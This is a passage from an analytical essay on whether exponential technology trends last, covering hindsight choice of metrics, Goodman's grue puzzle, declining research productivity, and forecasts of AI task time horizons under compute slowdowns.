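| Fastest crewed vehicle | Airships, aeroplanes, rocket planes, spacecraft | 8% a year, 1884–1967 | Spacecraft went nearly nine times as fast as the trend | Almost no growth since 1969 |
| Computation per dollar | Vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits | Doubled every 11 to 14 months, 1985–2006 | Gains of ninefold and twofold | Doubled about every two years on GPUs |
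| Light per pound, Britain | Candles, gas, kerosene, filament bulbs, fluorescent lamps, LEDs | 3.6% a year, 1950–2000 | Gradual gains, because people switched slowly | About 1.3% a year, 2000–23 |
| Cost of a genome | Sanger, massively parallel | Halved every 19.5 months, 2001–07 | 923-fold fall in four years | Halved every 5 months to 2011, about every 5 years since mid-2015 |
| AI time horizon | Pretrained models, reasoning models | Doubled every 7 months, 2019–23 | Faster growth | Doubled about every 3 months, 2025–26 |

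Four of the quantities kept improving and the two speeds stopped improving, but none kept its earlier growth rate. Computation per dollar comes closest, though even on AI chips it has grown more slowly than it did around the time Kurzweil made his forecasts.

The three fastest-improving quantities all involve information (numbers, DNA bases or text). Handling information takes little energy compared with moving a vehicle, so engineers could process more of it by shrinking the parts or running many at once. Spending on these technologies grew along with their performance. Vehicles are heavy, each gain in speed takes more energy than the last, and the funding ran out.

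Light is an exception to the pattern. It is a form of energy, yet a pound bought about 3,900 times as much of it in 2000 as in 1800. Other exceptions are measures of information handling that have done badly, such as 64-bit speed and memory per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre chips.

### Swapping one measure for another

A defender of Kurzweil's claim can always respond to a flat curve by choosing a broader variable. When wheel-driven cars stopped getting faster, the defender could plot jet cars instead, then aircraft, spacecraft, uncrewed probes and finally video calls. If every such swap is legitimate, no evidence could count against the claim, so trends that continue can't support it either. This is the problem of hindsight selection, which means choosing the variable after seeing which one gives a smooth curve.

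It takes little luck to find a variable that works in hindsight. Suppose that a field has 20 plausible measures of progress, and that each has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping its growth rate for the next two decades. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Someone who looked back and reported only the best measure in each field would find a lasting trend in nearly nine fields out of ten. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that share, but people can raise it by also choosing the start date and the boundaries of the technology.

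Kelly treats such swaps as normal. He wrote in The Technium that "definitions and metrics shift over time to accommodate new substitute technologies". One of his examples is the American railway network, which grew exponentially in the nineteenth century and then levelled off, while people travelled ever more miles by road and air. The measure here changes from length of track to miles travelled, and miles travelled is the kind of total he had left out of his own collection.

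Other switches between measures reflect a real change in what people want. Kelly describes how digital camera makers increased the number of pixels exponentially for about a decade, until buyers had enough pixels and began to care about speed and pictures in low light. Switching to the new measures was sensible, but their growth shouldn't count as a success for anyone who had forecast the number of pixels.

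Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck". He pointed out that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, go on to Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration would wind down. He did not believe this forecast, but he thought it essentially similar to Kurzweil's optimistic ones. He added that someone in the 1960s could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, votes for women and the civil rights movement as an accelerating curve of moral progress, heading for a climax in about 1969. Kurzweil's own website republished the essay with an introduction that included the question of whether such trends rest on "an arbitrary selection of milestones and paradigm shifts".

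Lanier's curves have no unit, so anyone can decide which events belong on them. It is much harder to choose convenient points for computation per dollar, which has a unit, but people can still choose the unit itself.

### Why a good fit cannot settle the choice

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle that shows why past data can't determine this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and is therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

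The definition of the official land speed record depends on a date, which is the same feature that makes "grue" look like a trick. Until 1964 the record was the speed of the fastest car with driven wheels, and since then it has been the speed of the fastest vehicle on wheels.

Banning definitions that mention a date doesn't solve the puzzle either. Goodman imagined a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Speakers of that language would need a date to define "green". Measures of computing raise a similar difficulty. A climate scientist who counts 64-bit operations would say chipmakers changed the unit when they began to advertise 4-bit speeds, while an AI company that counts the operations a neural network can use would say the unit stayed the same.

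Goodman's own solution was to project the terms that people have often projected before, which he called entrenched. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue". If two hypotheses conflict and neither uses a better entrenched term, neither may be projected.

Land speed in 1965 was such a case. Extending the official car record to 1997 gave about 2,200 mph, while extending the combined record of road and rail vehicles gave about 1,190 mph. Because "car" and "land vehicle" are both ordinary terms, a forecaster following Goodman's rule would have trusted neither number. Both were much too high, since the actual record in 1997 was 763 mph.

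The rule excludes contrived measures, but it doesn't show which familiar ones will last. In 1953, speed was far more familiar than computation per dollar. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment fails even as a solution to the original puzzle.

According to Kelly, Gordon Moore extrapolated several features of chipmaking in a 1975 speech "just to demonstrate how ridiculous it is to extrapolate exponentials". The silicon wafers from which factories cut chips had been growing as fast as the number of components on a chip. On that trend, wafers would have been nearly two metres wide by 2000, but they reached only 30 centimetres. Only the component trend lasted, although both came from the same industry over the same years. To predict which would last, a forecaster needed to know what larger wafers and extra components were good for.

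### What buyers want

The best reply to the charge of hindsight selection is that some measures can be justified without appealing to how well they fit the data. People who buy computers want calculations and mostly don't care about transistors, so they will pay for whichever method supplies more calculations, even if it doesn't use smaller transistors. This is a reason to expect the trend in computation per dollar to outlast any single method. Someone could have made this argument in 1950, before the curve existed.

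Lanier joked about dinosaurs who debate the trend in their own size and predict descendants tall enough to touch the Moon. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas better price-performance is clearly an advantage for a technology. He also argued that specialists tend to judge a whole field by the method they currently use. In his account, biochemists in 1985 doubted a plan to sequence the rest of the human genome in 15 years because they had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it. The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, 13 years after it began.

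Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a debate about how suddenly AI will advance, in which a similar argument comes up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects steady progress on whatever people are trying to improve, with sudden changes possible in everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a more sudden advance, objects that progress looks gradual only in retrospect, once somebody knows which metric to graph. The post illustrates his point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better benchmark score, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is constant on this scale, but people might discover that it was the right scale only afterwards.

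DNA sequencing is evidence against Christiano's rule, at least over a few years. Laboratories were trying hard to cut the cost of sequencing a genome, yet that cost fell 21-fold in a single year.

Buyers also want different things, so knowing what they want still leaves more than one measure to choose from. On ordinary processors, buyers who need many calculations at once have gained far more per dollar since 2000 than buyers who need one long calculation to finish sooner. The reply is a good reason to reject transistor counts, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between these buyers' measures.

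### Four criteria and the six cases

A forecaster who wants to choose a variable in advance might require four things: that users value the function, that the variable is not close to a physical limit, that its definition stays fixed, and that somebody names it before the forecast period.

| Variable | Valued by users | Ceiling far off | Definition fixed | Named by | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
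| Land speed | By few | No agreed ceiling | No, changed in 1964 | 1979 | Stopped |
| Crewed speed | By governments, until 1969 | Yes | Yes | 1961 | Stopped |
| Computation per dollar | Yes | Yes | No | 1999 | Slowed |
| Light per pound | Yes | Partly | Yes | 1996 | Slowed |
| Cost of a genome | Yes | Yes | Mostly | 2003, as cost per base | Sped up, then slowed |
| AI time horizon | Partly | No ceiling | Mostly | 2025 | Sped up |

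A variable can do well on all four and still be hard to forecast, as the cost of a genome shows.

Asking whether users value the function being measured is a useful way to rule out poor variables, but buyers can lose interest, as they did with camera pixels. A better question is whether they would pay for the next tenfold gain. In 1969, it was already doubtful that they would pay for a tenfold gain in the speed of crewed vehicles.

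The ceiling test works for lumens per watt and percentage scores, which have maximums that anyone can calculate, but not for top speed. The speed of light is about 27,000 times Apollo 10's record, so the trend would have taken decades to reach it. Rising costs stopped the trend first, so a forecaster should also ask how much more the next gain will cost than the last one did.

When a forecaster fixes the definition and names the variable early, other people can check whether the forecast came true, but this does not make the trend last. Light has the most stable unit of the six, but its growth slowed. Computation per dollar kept growing even though the meaning of a "calculation" kept changing. Stine named his speed curve in 1961, and it failed within a decade.

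For AI, the real test began only in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues published the time horizon. They thought training models as agents was more likely to raise the growth rate above its 2019–24 level than to lower it, and they were right. They based this on how developers were changing their training methods, which could not be inferred from the curve. They also expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

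### Why some trends last

A forecaster who can't rely on how well a trend fit past data needs to know what keeps the trend going. The main explanations imply different outcomes if spending stopped growing.

Kelly argues that rapid exponential progress comes from making things smaller. The examples he collected, which doubled in performance every 8 to 30 months, all involve small things such as electrons, bits and genes, for which energy matters little. The engineer Carver Mead calculated in the 1960s that a chip's efficiency rises with the cube of the reduction in scale, so halving its dimensions makes it eight times as efficient. By contrast, the power a record car needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power.

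IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* gives figures that fit this contrast. American maize yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbines rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century. The energy needed to make steel fell by about 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2010. Intercontinental travel is a partial exception, because its speed grew by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958 before levelling off. These figures are better evidence of a difference in speed than of a difference in kind, because steady growth of 2% a year is also exponential.

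If spending stopped growing, Kelly would expect the trend to continue, perhaps with a longer doubling time. He guesses that if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, scientists would still have seen "chips improving exponentially as constant linear effort is applied". His view is hard to reconcile with the history of chips since 2005. Transistors kept shrinking for years after clock speeds stopped rising, and much of the later growth in computation per dollar came from specialised circuits and numbers with fewer bits.

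Another explanation is that companies jump to a new technology when the old one nears its limits. Each jump requires a technology that is nearly ready and enough customers to pay for it. The cost of a leading chip factory has doubled about every four years, so the market has to keep growing to pay for the next one. If sales stopped growing, an industry that could afford eight such factories could afford only one after 12 years. Under this explanation, jumps would then become rarer and eventually stop. Nuclear rockets failed in a similar way because they had no paying customer.

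Many people in the chip industry believed that Moore's law lasted because companies expected it to. From the 1990s, suppliers could see from an industry roadmap what performance chipmakers would need and when. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1996. He also recalled that when companies realised they were introducing a new generation of chips every three years, they moved to every two years to get ahead of their rivals. Competition also changed the pace of improvement in hard disks. IBM increased their density by about 25% a year until smaller competitors began to catch up, then ordered an increase of 60% a year in 1990.

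Kelly replies that exponential trends often start before anyone notices them. Disk storage, for instance, began improving exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore published his plot. Kelly also cites Kurzweil's chart of computing. Its pre-war part is doubtful, but the rapid growth after 1945 still began about 20 years before Moore's plot.

Kelly's argument about solar panels is weaker. He asks why they don't improve exponentially if belief is enough to make a technology do so, but Farmer and Lafond found that panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year for decades.

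The failure of the roadmap's clock speed forecasts is better evidence against the self-fulfilling view. A shared target can coordinate suppliers and change the pace, but it can't remove heat from a chip. Under the self-fulfilling view, a spending freeze would do the most harm if companies stopped expecting their rivals to keep up, because each would then have less reason to stay on schedule.

### Rising research effort

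Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at how much research it takes to keep a trend going. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Chip density had grown by about 35% a year (a logarithmic rate) for nearly half a century, doubling every two years. The chart of this steady growth didn't show the rapidly growing research effort needed to sustain it. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year.

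A simple model shows what would happen if the effort stopped growing. Let A be chip density, relative to today's, and S the number of researchers, and suppose that progress gets harder as chips improve:

growth rate = k × S × A^(−b)

where k is a constant. For growth to have stayed at 35% while S rose by 6.8% a year, b must be 0.068/0.35, or about 0.19. If S then stays fixed, the growth rate after t years is

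0.35 / (1 + 0.068t)

The doubling time lengthens from two years to 3.3 years after 10 years and to 4.7 years after 20. Over those 20 years, density rises about 80-fold instead of 1,100-fold. Progress continues but is no longer exponential, contrary to Kelly's guess about constant effort.

Chips may be an unusual case. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that transistors are approaching the size of atoms while factories get more expensive, and that these two causes of falling productivity are hard to separate. If the atomic limit explains most of the fall, a new method of computing could reverse it. Bloom and colleagues also measured density, which Kurzweil rejects as too narrow, but using computation per dollar instead would not help his case much, because its growth on ordinary processors has slowed sharply since 2005.

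Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in fields where atoms are not the obstacle. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. They also considered whether new product lines might make up for declines within old ones, much as Kurzweil's new paradigms do. For the whole American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold, so new industries had not restored it. This is only indirect evidence about any single function, since economic growth combines thousands of them, but it suggests that successors usually arrive only because people spend more and more on finding them.

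More money can still speed up progress in the short term. Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate guessed that less than twice the research budget would double the growth rate of disk density. Even if he was right about a single budget increase, keeping up the faster rate for decades would take further budget increases.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask the same question about AI. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and companies improve algorithms by running experiments that also use compute. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If spending had then stopped growing, compute would have increased only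 as fast as chips got cheaper. Assuming that meant a doubling every 20 months, the horizon's doubling time would have risen from seven months to about 20.

One projection uses OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, models reach a horizon of one working month at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. But the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth has not stayed constant. Since early 2025, horizons have doubled about every three months, while training compute has grown about as fast as before. At that pace, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would reach a working month in early 2027, before spending growth is expected to slow.

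Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up their own development by replacing human researchers. Yudkowsky raised that possibility against Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, asking whether minds running a million times as fast as human ones would still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of computing hardware. Such minds would have to wait for factories and experiments, so they would speed up progress by far less than a millionfold. But a company whose AI systems do research can increase its research effort without hiring anyone, and METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this.
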